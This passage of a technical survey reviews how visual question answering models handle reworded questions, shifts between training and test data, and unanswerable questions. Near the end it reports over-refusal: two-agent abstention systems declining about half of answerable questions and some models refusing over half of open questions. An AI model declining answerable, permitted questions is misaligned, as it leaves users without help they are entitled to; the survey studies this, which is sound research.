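*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) measured how often rewording a question changed a model's answer on NaturalBench, the benchmark of confusing image pairs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same answer to every wording on a little over 60% of the questions. For one picture, it answered "yes" to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" and "no" to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?"

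Flips also tend to occur on the same questions. In the blue-banana experiments of Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, the answers to all eight wordings of the colour question matched in 81.7% of cases for three of the smaller models. If each new wording had independently flipped the answer at the average rate of 6.1%, all eight answers would have matched only about 64% of the time.

Rosenfeld and colleagues found that a model's answer is more likely to be correct if it stays the same when the question is rephrased. Asking a question in several ways can therefore reveal some doubtful answers, but not errors that the model repeats under every wording.

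Nobody seems to have published flip rates for the strongest commercial models of 2026. The closest evidence comes from the pathology study, where rates ranged from 8% to 23% across models including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, and from the two smaller commercial models in PSF-Med.

### Consistent without the image

A model that answers "no" to every question about a collapsed lung never changes its answer when the question is reworded, whatever the X-ray shows. If nine in ten patients have healthy lungs, it is also right 90% of the time. The flip rate compares a model's answers only with each other, so it cannot show whether they depend on the image. Researchers therefore have to test visual grounding separately from stability under rewording.

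SlideChat, the most stable model in the pathology study, appears to make little use of the image. It answered 74.82% of questions correctly with the slide and 74.41% without it. The language model it is built on scored 43.52% without the slide, so most of SlideChat's advantage seems to come from answer patterns it learned in training. However, ignoring the image does not guarantee stability, since the text-only Qwen3 model also flipped its answers.

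Sadanandan and Behzadan tested whether three medical models based their answers on the image, using 2,499 questions about whether a finding was present. They replaced each X-ray first with a grey image and then with another patient's X-ray.

| Model | Flip rate | Same answer with a grey image | Answer changes with another patient's X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4 | 85.0 | 19.6 |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2 | 66.4 | 30.8 |
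| CheXagent | 28.1 | 71.2 | 26.4 |

MedGemma-27B changed its answers least often when questions were rephrased, but it also depended least on the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest there may be a trade-off between stability and grounding in current models.

The evidence for a general trade-off is weak. CheXagent flipped its answers more often than MedGemma-4B but seemed to depend less on the image. The order of the two MedGemma models is also reversed in the main results for the same source, where MedGemma-27B flipped more often. And when MedGemma-27B gives the same answer for two patients, that answer may be correct for both.

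Other results suggest that flips can come from poor grounding. In a sample of 200 PadChest questions, the share of attention that fell on the relevant part of the X-ray was 8.4% when the answer flipped and 14.2% when it did not. In *PARC*, more consistent models were also more reliable. Its consistency score includes changes that should alter the answer, so a model cannot score well by always giving the same answer.

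### Training models to be consistent

In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), Sadanandan and Behzadan fine-tuned MedGemma-4B on 500 pairs of questions to make it change its answer less often when a question is rephrased. They used LoRA, which leaves the model's original parameters fixed and trains only added ones, in this case about 0.1% of the model's size.

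They first trained the model only to give the same probabilities of "yes" and "no" for both wordings. It learned to answer "Yes" to everything, which made it perfectly consistent and no more accurate than chance. They then added a second term to the loss:

loss = difference between the two wordings' probabilities + penalty for wrong answers

A model that always outputs "Yes" does well on the first term but badly on the second. The table shows the results, in per cent, of training with both terms.

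| Test set | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, 158 questions | 14.6 | 4.4 | 84.2 | 82.3 |
| PadChest, 250 questions | 13.6 | 7.8 | 66.4 | 69.4 |

On MIMIC-CXR, the source of the training data, flips fell from 23 to 7, or by 69.6%. Accuracy fell by three questions, which is well within chance. Flips on PadChest fell by about 43%, so the benefit partly carried over to X-rays from another country.

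*PSF-Med* gives more reason for caution about other datasets. Fine-tuning all 34 layers gave the model the lowest flip rate on MIMIC-CXR, but its accuracy on PadChest was 40.0%, compared with 59.0% without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning only five layers raised PadChest accuracy to 82.1%, but the gain was only 3 points on the smaller test in the table, which has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. Much of the larger gain may therefore have come from the model answering "yes" more often.

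Sadanandan and Behzadan also looked for the cause of the flips inside MedGemma-4B. They split the model's hidden states into features and found one that often changed when the answer flipped. Removing that change reversed 23 of 158 flips. Switching the feature off for all questions lowered the flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8% and accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. It also made the model slightly more sensitive to the image, so in this case greater stability did not weaken grounding.

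It is unclear what the feature represents. *PSF-Med* describes it as a response to formal language and reports that it is nearly inactive for "Does this show X?" The LoRA study reports that it is strongly active for the same wording and concludes that it distinguishes questions about whether something is present from questions about ruling it out.

Sadanandan and Behzadan tested a simpler remedy that needs no access to the model. They rewrote every question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?", which lowered the flip rate from 15.6% to 12.4% but also lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. The model always gives the same answer to the same input, so some rewritten questions must still have differed for flips to remain, perhaps because one said "pneumothorax" and another "collapsed lung".

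## Shifts between training and test data

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and its test data. For example, Sadanandan and Behzadan trained a model on American chest X-rays and also tested it on Spanish ones. In VQA, a shift can affect:

- the images, as when a model learns from sharp photographs and then meets blurred ones
- the questions, as when people word them differently or ask about new subjects
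- the answers, as when most plates are white in training and black in testing
- several of these at once

An answer shift is the most useful kind of shift for detecting reliance on language priors. Blurring a photograph makes it harder for any model, but a black plate is no harder to recognise than a white one. If most plates are white in training and black in testing, a model that does much worse on the test was probably relying on what was common in training.

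### Changing the priors

VQA v2 weakened the language priors by giving most questions a second image, but its training and test questions still have similar answers, so learning the remaining priors still pays off. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, rearranged the data so that it would not. They called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors", and made one version from each of the two VQA datasets. The second version, VQA-CP v2, takes three steps:

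1. Merge the training and validation questions of VQA v2.
2. Group the questions by their first few words and their correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" share a group if both answers are "white", while the same question about a black dog belongs to another group.
3. Put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, until the test set has about a third of the questions.

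The procedure also chooses training groups that contain words from the test groups. As a result, 99% of the distinct words in the test questions also appear in the training questions. The photographs in both sets come from the same collection.

Here is how the third step might divide 260 questions:

| Question begins | Answer | Number of questions | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is there a" | yes | 90 | training |
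| "Is there a" | no | 60 | test |
| "What sport is" | tennis | 70 | training |
| "What sport is" | skiing | 40 | test |

A model that learns only the usual answer to each type of question will say "yes" and "tennis" and get all 100 test questions wrong. On the real test set, this strategy scores 8.76% because annotators sometimes disagree and the VQA accuracy rule gives credit for less popular answers.

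Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested several models on VQA-CP v2 and compared the results with those from ordinary training and validation on VQA v2. The table gives VQA accuracy in per cent.

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for each question type | 32.06 | 8.76 |
| Question-only model | 43.01 | 15.95 |
| Deeper LSTM | 51.61 | 19.73 |
| Neural Module Networks, which assemble a network for each question | 51.62 | 27.47 |
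| SAN, which uses attention over the image | 52.02 | 24.96 |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 |

The two training sets have almost the same number of questions, so a lack of data can't explain the drops. MCB's accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 77.91% to 41.01%, which is worse than random guessing, so it was often giving the answer that had been common in training. On questions whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number, it lost only 11 points.

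These drops are good evidence that the models learn priors when the training data contain them. They are weaker evidence of how a model behaves after ordinary training, because VQA-CP makes the priors in its training set unusually strong. In the example above, no training question that begins "Is there a" has the answer "no", so a model can learn to answer those questions without using the image.

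Agrawal and colleagues also built GVQA, a model that recognises what is in the image separately from working out what kind of answer the question needs. It scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, about 6 points more than SAN, the model they based it on. On VQA v2 it scored 48.24%, about 4 points less than SAN.

### A penalty that reverses the answers

VQA-CP became the standard test for debiasing methods, which change a model or its training to make it rely less on priors. Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Language Priors with Self-supervised Learning for Visual Question Answering*, proposed one that raised the best accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 49.50% to 57.59%. They start with BUTD, the winner of the 2017 VQA Challenge, and train it normally at first. They then also show it each question with a random photograph and add a penalty to the loss:

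loss = ordinary loss + α × P(correct answer | question, random photograph)

The number α sets the strength of the penalty. The reasoning is that if a model answers "green" to a question about grass when the photograph shows a kitchen, it must be getting the answer from the question.

However, a model can also reduce this penalty by learning to give uncommon answers. Suppose that 90% of the training questions of some type have the answer "yes", and that the model says "yes" with probability p when the photograph is random. The average penalty, before multiplying by α, is

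0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8 × p

The average penalty is lowest when p is zero, so it pushes the model towards "no" whenever the picture doesn't help. In VQA-CP, "no" is then usually the right answer in the test. If only half of the training answers were "yes", the average penalty would be 0.5 for any p and wouldn't push the model towards "no".

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, tested a penalty of the same form, also with BUTD. They held out 8,000 questions from the VQA-CP training set to test the model on data without a shift. "Other" questions have answers that are neither yes/no nor a number.

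| Weight of the penalty | Held-out training questions | VQA-CP test | Test, yes/no only | Test, other only | VQA v2 after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.73 | 38.82 | 42.98 | 43.95 | 59.93 |
| 5 | 59.28 | 51.15 | 75.06 | 45.99 | 59.22 |
| 12 | 54.24 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 44.20 | 57.24 |

The largest weight shown raised the test score by more than 16 points, but it barely changed the score on "other" questions and lowered the score on held-out training questions by more than 10 points. The model had mostly replaced one set of default answers with another. The smaller weight may have produced a real improvement of about 2 points on "other" questions.

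### Three flaws in how researchers used VQA-CP

Teney and colleagues found three practices that made results on VQA-CP look better than they were. The first is to rely on how the dataset was made. To show how far this can go, they wrote a program that doesn't use the image. It matches the first words of a question to a question type and picks an answer at random, favoring answers that were rarer in training. It scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions, more than any published method they compared it with. Because it got almost none of the other questions right, its overall score was 31.81%, still slightly above GVQA's.

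Blocking the ordinary BUTD model's highest-scoring answer gave a similar result, raising accuracy on yes/no questions from 43% to 82%.

The second practice is tuning a method on the test set. VQA-CP has no validation set, so most researchers used test accuracy to choose settings such as the weight of a penalty or when to stop training. The settings that reverse the answers score best, so a method can exploit the reversal even if its designers never intended it to.

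The third is to retrain the model on VQA v2 before checking its ordinary accuracy. Retraining produces a different model, and answers in VQA v2 are more evenly distributed, so a penalty that reverses answer frequencies has little effect there. In the table above, the strongest penalty lowers accuracy on held-out VQA-CP questions by 10.5 points, but appears to lower it by only 2.7 after retraining.

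Teney and colleagues still considered VQA-CP useful and gave guidelines for it:

- Test the same trained model on both shifted and unshifted data, holding out 8,000 training questions for the unshifted test.
- Concentrate on "other" questions, which are much harder to answer by guessing.
- Tune the baseline as carefully as the new method, and average small gains over several training runs.
- Check where an improvement comes from, for example by showing that it grows with the weight of the penalty.

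The last guideline matters because a method can work for reasons unrelated to its design. *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) describes some methods that train a model to attend to the parts of an image that people consider relevant. These methods did well on VQA-CP, but other researchers later found that training the model to attend to random parts worked at least as well.

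### Rare answers in ordinary data

Kervadec and colleagues built a test that leaves the training data alone. Their benchmark, GQA-OOD, uses GQA's narrow groups of questions, such as those about the colour of roses, and compares a model's accuracy on common and rare answers within each group. The groups must have uneven answers, which they measure by entropy:

normalised entropy = entropy of the answers / highest possible entropy for that number of answers

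They keep groups with a normalised entropy below 0.9. An answer counts as rare if it occurs no more than 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group. Suppose 70 of 100 roses are red, 15 white, 10 pink and 5 blue. The normalised entropy is 0.66, so they keep the group. The average answer occurs 25 times, so the limit is 30, and white, pink and blue are the rare answers.

Researchers can calculate both scores for a model trained on GQA in the usual way. They don't have to retrain it, and a separate validation set with the same kind of shift means they don't have to tune it on the test set. These are some of the test results, in per cent:

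| Model | Common answers | Rare answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question-only model | 34.8 | 24.0 |
| BUTD | 49.1 | 42.1 |
| MCAN | 53.4 | 46.5 |
| LXMERT | 57.7 | 49.8 |

The gap of 7 or 8 points for the models that use images is modest, partly because the limit of 1.2 includes answers that are not very rare. LXMERT wrongly gave a common answer on 25% of the rare-answer questions. When Kervadec and colleagues lowered the limit to 0.3, this share rose to 42%.

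Poor vision seems to cause much of the problem. Kervadec and colleagues also trained a model on a correct list of the objects in each picture instead of image features, and its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was. The other models may therefore give common answers when they can't recognise the objects in a picture.

VQA-CE consists of questions on which simple rules fail. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Question-Based Biases* that VQA-CP covers only shortcuts in the question, whereas a model can also combine a word with an object in the picture. A program searched the VQA v2 training set for shortcuts and found about 1.12 million rules, about 90% of which use both words and objects. Under one rule, the answer is "tennis" if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the picture contains a racket. This rule was right for 98% of the 667 training questions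 it applied to.

The rule fails on "What sport field is in the background?" when a tennis player stands in front of a soccer field. VQA-CE consists of the 63,298 validation questions on which every matching rule gives the wrong answer. On another 147,681 questions, at least one rule is right. BUTD scored 33.9% on VQA-CE and 76.7% on the other set. ViLBERT, a model with extra training on captioned images, scored 39.2% and 80.5%.

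Shortcuts probably explain only part of these large gaps. A question with a common answer is likely to match at least one shortcut rule that predicts that answer, so VQA-CE has fewer "yes" and "no" answers and more unusual ones. Even a model that used no shortcuts would presumably find questions with unusual answers harder.

Neither benchmark confirms the large gains that debiasing methods made on VQA-CP. The table shows how each method changed BUTD's accuracy, in points. The first two columns come from Dancette and colleagues and the third from Kervadec and colleagues.

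| Method added to BUTD | VQA-CP v2 | VQA-CE | Rare answers in GQA-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUBi | +4.5 | −1.7 | −6.4 |
| Learned-Mixin | +12.3 | +0.4 | −9.9 |
| Learned-Mixin with CSS | +19.2 | +0.5 | – |
| Random-photograph penalty | +15.6 | +0.5 | – |

RUBi and Learned-Mixin both use a second predictor that receives only the question or its type. During training, this predictor accounts for what can be guessed from that input, to reduce how much the main model learns the priors. On GQA-OOD, both methods lowered accuracy on rare answers as well as common ones, so reducing a model's reliance on priors apparently doesn't improve its use of the image.

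### Nine shortcuts at once

A method that removes one shortcut may leave others untouched. To check for this, Si, Meng and colleagues (*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, 2022) built VQA-VS to test the same model on nine shifted test sets. They merged the VQA v2 questions and randomly chose 70% for training, 5% for validation and 25% for an ordinary test. They then grouped the questions in nine ways and, for each grouping, picked out the test questions with rare answers. Four groupings use only words, such as the question type or a keyword, two use objects in the picture, and three combine words and objects.

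The keyword is the word most closely tied to the answer. The measure for a word w and an answer a is

log [ number of questions with both / (number with w × number with a / total number) ]

If "banana" occurs in 1,000 of 100,000 questions and "yellow" is the answer to 2,000, they would occur together 20 times by chance. If they occur together 600 times, the ratio of actual to expected co-occurrences is 30, and "banana" is likely to be the keyword.

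Si and colleagues found that Learned-Mixin improved BUTD on only a few of the nine sets, even though it does well on VQA-CP. They also disagree with Kervadec and colleagues about validation. They argue that researchers should choose a model's settings on unshifted data, because nobody knows in advance how real data will shift. This rule is stricter and protects better against the kind of tuning that spoiled results on VQA-CP.

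### Ten datasets and one fine-tuned model

FRAMES-VQA, the 2025 benchmark by Huang and colleagues, applies this idea to a VLM. They fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B on VQA v2 and tested it on nine other datasets. Six are "near" VQA v2, mostly because they reuse its questions or images, and three are "far" from it.

Two of the near datasets contain edited photographs. IV-VQA removes an object that doesn't matter to the question, so the answer stays the same. CV-VQA removes one that does, so erasing one of three zebras, for instance, changes the answer to "How many zebras are there?" from 3 to 2.

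The table gives accuracy in per cent before fine-tuning, after ordinary fine-tuning, and after fine-tuning with FTP and SPD, two methods designed to make a model more robust.

| Dataset | What differs from VQA v2 | Before | Ordinary | FTP | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 validation | nothing | 54.42 | 86.29 | 81.77 | 87.39 |
| IV-VQA | irrelevant object removed | 63.95 | 94.43 | 92.61 | 95.25 |
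| CV-VQA | relevant object removed | 44.72 | 69.36 | 67.93 | 68.85 |
| VQA-Rephrasings | wording | 50.10 | 78.90 | 76.66 | 79.48 |
| VQA-CP | answers | 54.29 | 86.21 | 81.41 | 87.27 |
| VQA-CE | shortcuts fail | 30.68 | 71.73 | 64.14 | 73.52 |
| AdVQA | questions written to fool a model | 30.46 | 49.82 | 50.99 | 50.90 |
| TextVQA (far) | requires reading | 14.86 | 42.08 | 49.12 | 43.56 |
| OK-VQA (far) | requires outside knowledge | 28.60 | 48.30 | 51.07 | 50.11 |
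| VizWiz (far) | blind people's photographs and questions | 16.84 | 22.92 | 25.67 | 23.05 |

Some of these datasets were harder or easier than VQA v2 even before fine-tuning, as the first column of scores shows. PaliGemma scored 24 points lower on VQA-CE than on VQA v2 before it was fine-tuned on VQA v2, and fine-tuning narrowed the gap to 15 points. Shortcuts learned in fine-tuning therefore can't explain the whole gap. IV-VQA was about 10 points easier than VQA v2 before fine-tuning, so its high score doesn't mean that removing objects helps. Comparing each answer before and after the edit would be a better measure of that effect.

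Much of the improvement from fine-tuning may also come from learning to answer in one or two words. LLaVA-7B scored 3.27% on VQA v2 before fine-tuning and 72.49% after training on a tenth of the data. Before fine-tuning, it was probably writing full sentences, which exact matching rejects. Poor vision would not explain such a low score in a VLM that can describe photographs.

### Measuring the size of a shift

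Huang and colleagues also measured how far each dataset is from the VQA v2 training set. They took the numbers in PaliGemma's last layer for each example and averaged them into one list, z. They then calculated the Mahalanobis distance between this list and the training examples:

distance = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Here μ is the average list for the training examples, and Σ records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. With a single number, the distance is how many standard deviations an example lies from the average. With two unrelated numbers whose standard deviations are 1 and 10, an example that is 3 away from the average on the first and 10 away on the second has a distance of √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2. The difference of 3 counts for more than the difference of 10 because it is larger relative to its standard deviation.

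Larger distances between training and test data went with lower accuracy, with correlations of −0.74 for images, −0.63 for questions and −0.78 for both together. These correlations rest on only a few datasets, and the more distant ones are also harder in ways that distance doesn't measure, such as requiring outside knowledge. CV-VQA edits images in ways that change the answer but hardly change the kind of picture, such as removing one zebra. It had the smallest distances of all, but accuracy on it was still 17 points lower than on VQA v2.

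Unusual questions contributed more to the large distances than unusual images did. Among the examples with the largest combined distances, about 46% had an unusual question with an ordinary image, and only 10% had the reverse.

Huang and colleagues then compared how much the model attended to text and to the image. Words in familiar questions attended 1.9 times as much to other words as to the image, compared with 1.4 times for unfamiliar questions. They suggest that the model may use text shortcuts when a question is familiar. That is possible, but many of the unfamiliar questions require the model to read something in the picture, which would also direct more attention to the image.

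### Keeping a model close to where it started

Robust fine-tuning methods are designed to train a model on a new task while preserving its existing abilities. The simplest, linear probing, trains only the last layer. LP-FT does this first and then trains the rest. WiSE-FT fine-tunes normally and then averages the old and new parameters.

FTP limits how far each layer may move from its original parameters:

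new parameters = original parameters + change / max(1, size of change / limit)

If the change has size 6 and the limit is 2, FTP cuts the change to a third. FTP learns the limit during training. SPD is more selective and pulls a layer back only when the next training step would go against the changes made to that layer so far.

The table shows averages in per cent.

| Method | VQA v2 | Six near datasets | Three far datasets | All nine |
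|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 54.42 | 45.70 | 20.10 | 37.17 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.29 | 75.08 | 37.77 | 62.64 |
| Linear probing | 78.24 | 67.39 | 30.23 | 55.00 |
| LP-FT | 85.97 | 73.38 | 31.23 | 59.33 |
| WiSE-FT | 71.36 | 63.27 | 33.91 | 53.48 |
| FTP | 81.77 | 72.29 | 41.95 | 62.18 |
| SPD | 87.39 | 75.88 | 38.91 | 63.55 |

All of these runs used LoRA. SPD has the best overall average, but it beats ordinary fine-tuning by only 0.9 points on the nine shifted datasets and by 1.1 points on VQA v2 itself. It seems to have made the model slightly more accurate in general without reducing how much accuracy it loses under a shift. FTP has a clearer effect, gaining about 4 points on the far datasets and losing about as much on VQA v2. Someone who expects users' questions to differ greatly from the training data might accept that trade-off.

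WiSE-FT did badly because it was designed for cases where fine-tuning lowers accuracy on shifted data. This often happens in image classification, where mixing in the parameters from before fine-tuning can help. Fine-tuning improved PaliGemma on all nine shifted datasets, so mixing them in only made it worse.

Fine-tuning sometimes makes a model less robust. In *PSF-Med*, it lowered MedGemma-4B's accuracy on Spanish X-rays. When Huang and colleagues trained all of PaliGemma's parameters on a tenth of VQA v2, the model averaged 60.7% on the near datasets, about 14 points less than with LoRA on the full data.

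The same model scored 95.8% on VQA v2 validation questions, which is surprisingly high given that people score about 81%. A model can beat individual people under the VQA scoring rule by learning which answer is most popular, but a score this high from so little data may have another cause, such as overlap between the training and validation samples.

### Why VQA-CP looks easy for PaliGemma

PaliGemma scored 86.21% on VQA-CP and 86.29% on VQA v2, while the models of 2017 lost more than 20 points between the two. The shift in VQA-CP is between its training and test sets, but Huang and colleagues used only the test set. Their model was trained on VQA v2, where "Is there a" questions have both "yes" and "no" answers, so it wasn't exposed to the misleading priors in VQA-CP's training set. Its similar scores therefore don't show that it has overcome language priors.

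The VQA-CP test set also includes questions PaliGemma had trained on. It has 219,928 questions, but VQA v2 has only 214,354 validation questions, so at least 5,574 must come from the VQA v2 training set. The real number is probably far higher, because about 67% of the VQA v2 questions merged to make VQA-CP were training questions, and they were divided without regard to which set they came from. If the test set contains the same proportion, PaliGemma had already seen about 148,000 of its questions.

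This doesn't seem to have raised its score. PaliGemma did equally well on the two sets, both before and after fine-tuning, so either it memorised very little or something also raised its score on the VQA v2 validation questions. In any case, its VQA-CP result is not evidence that it is robust to an answer shift.

*VQA-GEN* (2023) has the same problem. Unni, Moraffah and Liu trained ViLT on VQA v2, and it scored 67.9% on VQA-CP. They took this as a sign that current models cope fairly well with shifts in text. By contrast, Dancette and colleagues left ViLBERT out of their VQA-CP results because it had already been trained on balanced data.

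The new part of *VQA-GEN* is more informative because it changes images and questions together. A program makes 19 versions of each photograph, with effects such as noise, fog and a watercolour style. It also makes 19 versions of each question, by translating it into French and back or by having ChatGPT rewrite it in the style of a professor or a schoolchild. ViLT scored 50.2% with changed images, 47.9% with changed questions and 42.3% with both. Changing both lowered the score by less than the sum of the two separate drops. Some rewritten questions may have changed in meaning, since Unni and colleagues describe checking the translations of only 10 questions by hand.

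### Shifts from unknown training data

Measuring a shift requires knowing both the training and test data. For PaliGemma, Huang and colleagues measured distances from the fine-tuning data, VQA v2, but the model had already been pretrained on many other images and texts. TextVQA is far from VQA v2 but may be close to some of the pretraining data. For commercial models whose makers don't disclose the training data, outsiders don't know what data to measure from. A high score on a supposedly shifted dataset may mean that the model is robust or that it has seen the questions before.

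The second possibility is realistic, since Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy rose on two benchmarks in *Mirage* when the prompt named the dataset.

Some tests still work when the training data are unknown. Researchers can fine-tune a model themselves and measure the effect, as in FRAMES-VQA, although this requires access to the model. They can also change one thing about an example and compare the results, as Alam did by reversing the rules of board games. This comparison is valid whatever the models were trained on, because each board serves as its own control.

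A third option is to test models on things that are rare in the world and so probably rare in any large training set, such as the four-eared rabbits in *CounterCount*. This becomes less reliable once a benchmark is public, since its images can end up in later models' training data.

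## Questions the image cannot answer

Blind people who photograph something to ask about it can't check the picture. They may have left the label of a soup can out of the frame or put a finger over the lens. Many of their questions are therefore unanswerable, meaning the image and text don't contain enough evidence to answer them. The right response is abstention, which means withholding an answer because evidence or confidence is insufficient.

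Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018), in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, built the VizWiz dataset from questions that blind people had asked through a phone app, by taking a picture and recording a spoken question. After removing anything that might identify someone, they had 31,173 questions, and ten paid workers answered each one. Workers could reply "unsuitable image" if the photograph was too poor, as with "What type of pills are these?", or "unanswerable" if it didn't show the answer, as with "Who is this mail for?" For 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the workers gave one of these two replies.

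Three models trained on VQA v2 scored only 6% to 7% on the unanswerable questions. Fine-tuning on VizWiz raised this to about 78%. One model's overall accuracy on VizWiz rose from 13.7% to 46.6%, and about three quarters of that gain came from unanswerable questions. However, accuracy on unanswerable questions alone can't show whether a model recognises them or just says "unanswerable" more often.

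A classifier can also identify many of these questions from the photograph alone. Gurari and colleagues trained classifiers to rank questions by how likely they were to be unanswerable. A classifier given only the photograph reached an average precision of 64%, compared with about 30% for a random ranking. Adding the question raised it to only 71.7%.

### Why a question has no answer

Blur is only one of several causes:

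| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing or degraded image | "What type of soup is this?", with a photograph too blurred to read |
| False premise | "What colour is the man's hat?", with a photograph of a bareheaded man |
| Image that does not match | "Which way is the dog facing?", with a photograph of an empty kitchen |
| Correct option left out | "What colour is the apple?", with a red apple and the options green, yellow and brown |

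A helpful model would respond differently to each cause. It might ask for a sharper photograph of the soup can, but tell the user that the man has no hat. When the problem is the list of options, the image does contain the answer. The mirage experiments found that models often describe an image even when none is provided.

Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *UNK-VQA*, made unanswerable questions by altering ones from VQA v2, in five ways:

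- replacing a noun with a related one, such as "bridge" with "tunnel"
- negating the question, as in "What is the dog not carrying?", which has countless answers
- swapping the photograph for a similar one that lacks the relevant objects
- blacking out the relevant object
- covering the object with another part of the same photograph

The altered questions exclude yes/no questions, because reversing one usually reverses its answer. They also stay close to the originals, since a model can easily detect a mismatch between a question and a random photograph. A language model filtered out unnatural wordings.

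Some questions still had an answer after these changes, so at least three workers judged each one. The final dataset has about 10,000 examples, both answerable and unanswerable. Blacking out the object made questions unanswerable more often than the other changes did, but a black rectangle is also an obvious sign of tampering.

### Dual accuracy

Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, paired each unanswerable question with an answerable version. Their benchmark, MM-UPD, has 2,095 unsolvable questions based on the multiple-choice benchmark MMBench, divided into three tests:

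- Absent answer detection removes the correct option.
- Incompatible answer set detection replaces all the options with those of another question.
- Incompatible visual question detection replaces the image with an unrelated one.

The third test excludes questions that fit almost any image. For example, "How many dogs are there?" can be answered with "zero" even for an image of an empty kitchen.

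Dual accuracy is the share of pairs for which a model answers the solvable version correctly and abstains on its unsolvable partner. A model that refuses both versions gets no credit for the pair, just as a model that says "yes" to both images of a balanced pair gets none under Q-Acc. The table shows how some simple strategies would score, in per cent.

| Strategy | Solvable version | Unsolvable version | Dual accuracy |
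|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Never refuse, and get every solvable question right | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse half the time at random, and otherwise answer as in the row above | 50 | 50 | 25 |

Dual accuracy can't be higher than accuracy on the solvable questions, so a low score may also reflect mistakes on those questions. Such mistakes were not the main problem for LLaVA-1.5-13B. It scored 74.4% on the solvable questions of the absent-answer test with a prompt designed for accuracy, but its dual accuracy with a plain prompt was 0.6%.

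### Absent, damaged and contradictory evidence

Newer models also rarely abstain unless the prompt tells them to. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) tested three frontier VLMs from 2025 on MM-AQA, a benchmark of 2,079 questions, of which 942 are unanswerable. A quarter of the questions come from science and engineering subjects in MMMU, and the rest are about long documents with text, tables and pictures.

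Madhusudhan and colleagues altered answerable questions in 22 ways, such as hiding a page or changing the numbers in a table. Two VLMs then checked each altered question. The researchers kept a question if both models labeled it unanswerable and discarded it if both could answer it. People reviewed the questions on which the models differed.

They tested each model alone, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a strong instruction that described the consequences of wrong answers. They also built two multi-agent systems, in which one copy of the model answers and another approves the answer or replaces it with "I don't know". One system makes a single pass, while the other allows up to three rounds of revision. In the table, the percentage before the slash is accuracy on answerable questions, and the percentage after it is the rate of abstention on unanswerable ones.

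| Questions | Model | Ordinary prompt | Strong instruction | Two agents, single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7 / 1.2 | 59.7 / 41.7 | 38.2 / 82.9 |
| MMMU | GPT-5 | 68.3 / 4.9 | 61.8 / 37.2 | 53.6 / 61.7 |
| MMMU | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0 / 4.0 | 47.3 / 18.2 | 36.0 / 56.2 |
| Documents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.3 / 17.0 | 64.6 / 71.2 | 46.2 / 85.2 |
| Documents | GPT-5 | 62.9 / 2.0 | 61.2 / 53.5 | 55.8 / 69.4 |
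| Documents | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 58.2 / 3.6 | 59.8 / 37.9 | 45.0 / 64.4 |

The second agent raised abstention, but on many answerable questions too. Judging by the overall abstention rates, the Claude system declined about half of the answerable MMMU questions and 42% of the answerable document questions. More rounds of revision did not help overall. No model or system scored above 65% on both answerable and unanswerable questions.

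Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models abstain when evidence is absent but try to interpret damaged or contradictory evidence. They compared the kinds of alteration in only one set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the strong instruction and step-by-step reasoning.

| Questions | Alteration | Number | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | evidence removed | 354 | 86.4 |
| Documents | numbers or tables corrupted | 196 | 71.4 |
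| Documents | question about a period the document does not cover | 54 | 64.8 |
| Documents | contradictory captions or units | 85 | 37.6 |
| MMMU | question rewritten to need unavailable information | 65 | 78.5 |
| MMMU | several answers made equally defensible | 48 | 45.8 |
| MMMU | image blurred, darkened or obstructed | 60 | 43.3 |
| MMMU | image masked or cropped | 80 | 26.2 |

The document results fit this conclusion, but the MMMU results don't fit neatly, because the model abstained least when part of the image was missing. Madhusudhan and colleagues explain both results by how obvious the problem is. A hidden page leaves a clear gap, whereas a cropped diagram still looks usable.

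Another possible explanation is that some of the MMMU questions remained answerable. Models can answer many MMMU questions without the image, so cropping a diagram may not remove all the evidence. The checks should have caught many such cases, but MM-AQA counts any answer to the ones they missed as a failure, even if it is correct.

### Refusals and their reasons

A refusal is any declining to answer, whether for lack of evidence or on grounds of policy. Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MoHoBench*, measured how often 28 models refused 12,158 open questions of four types:

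- questions that need outside context, such as why elephants have gathered by the water
- questions with a false premise, such as one that assumes a blizzard in the elephants' scene
- subjective or philosophical questions
- vague questions, such as one about "the thing" in a busy picture

The average refusal rate was 21.3%. Llama-3.2-90B-Vision refused most often, at 55.3%, and the similar-sized QVQ-72B refused least, at 7.4%.

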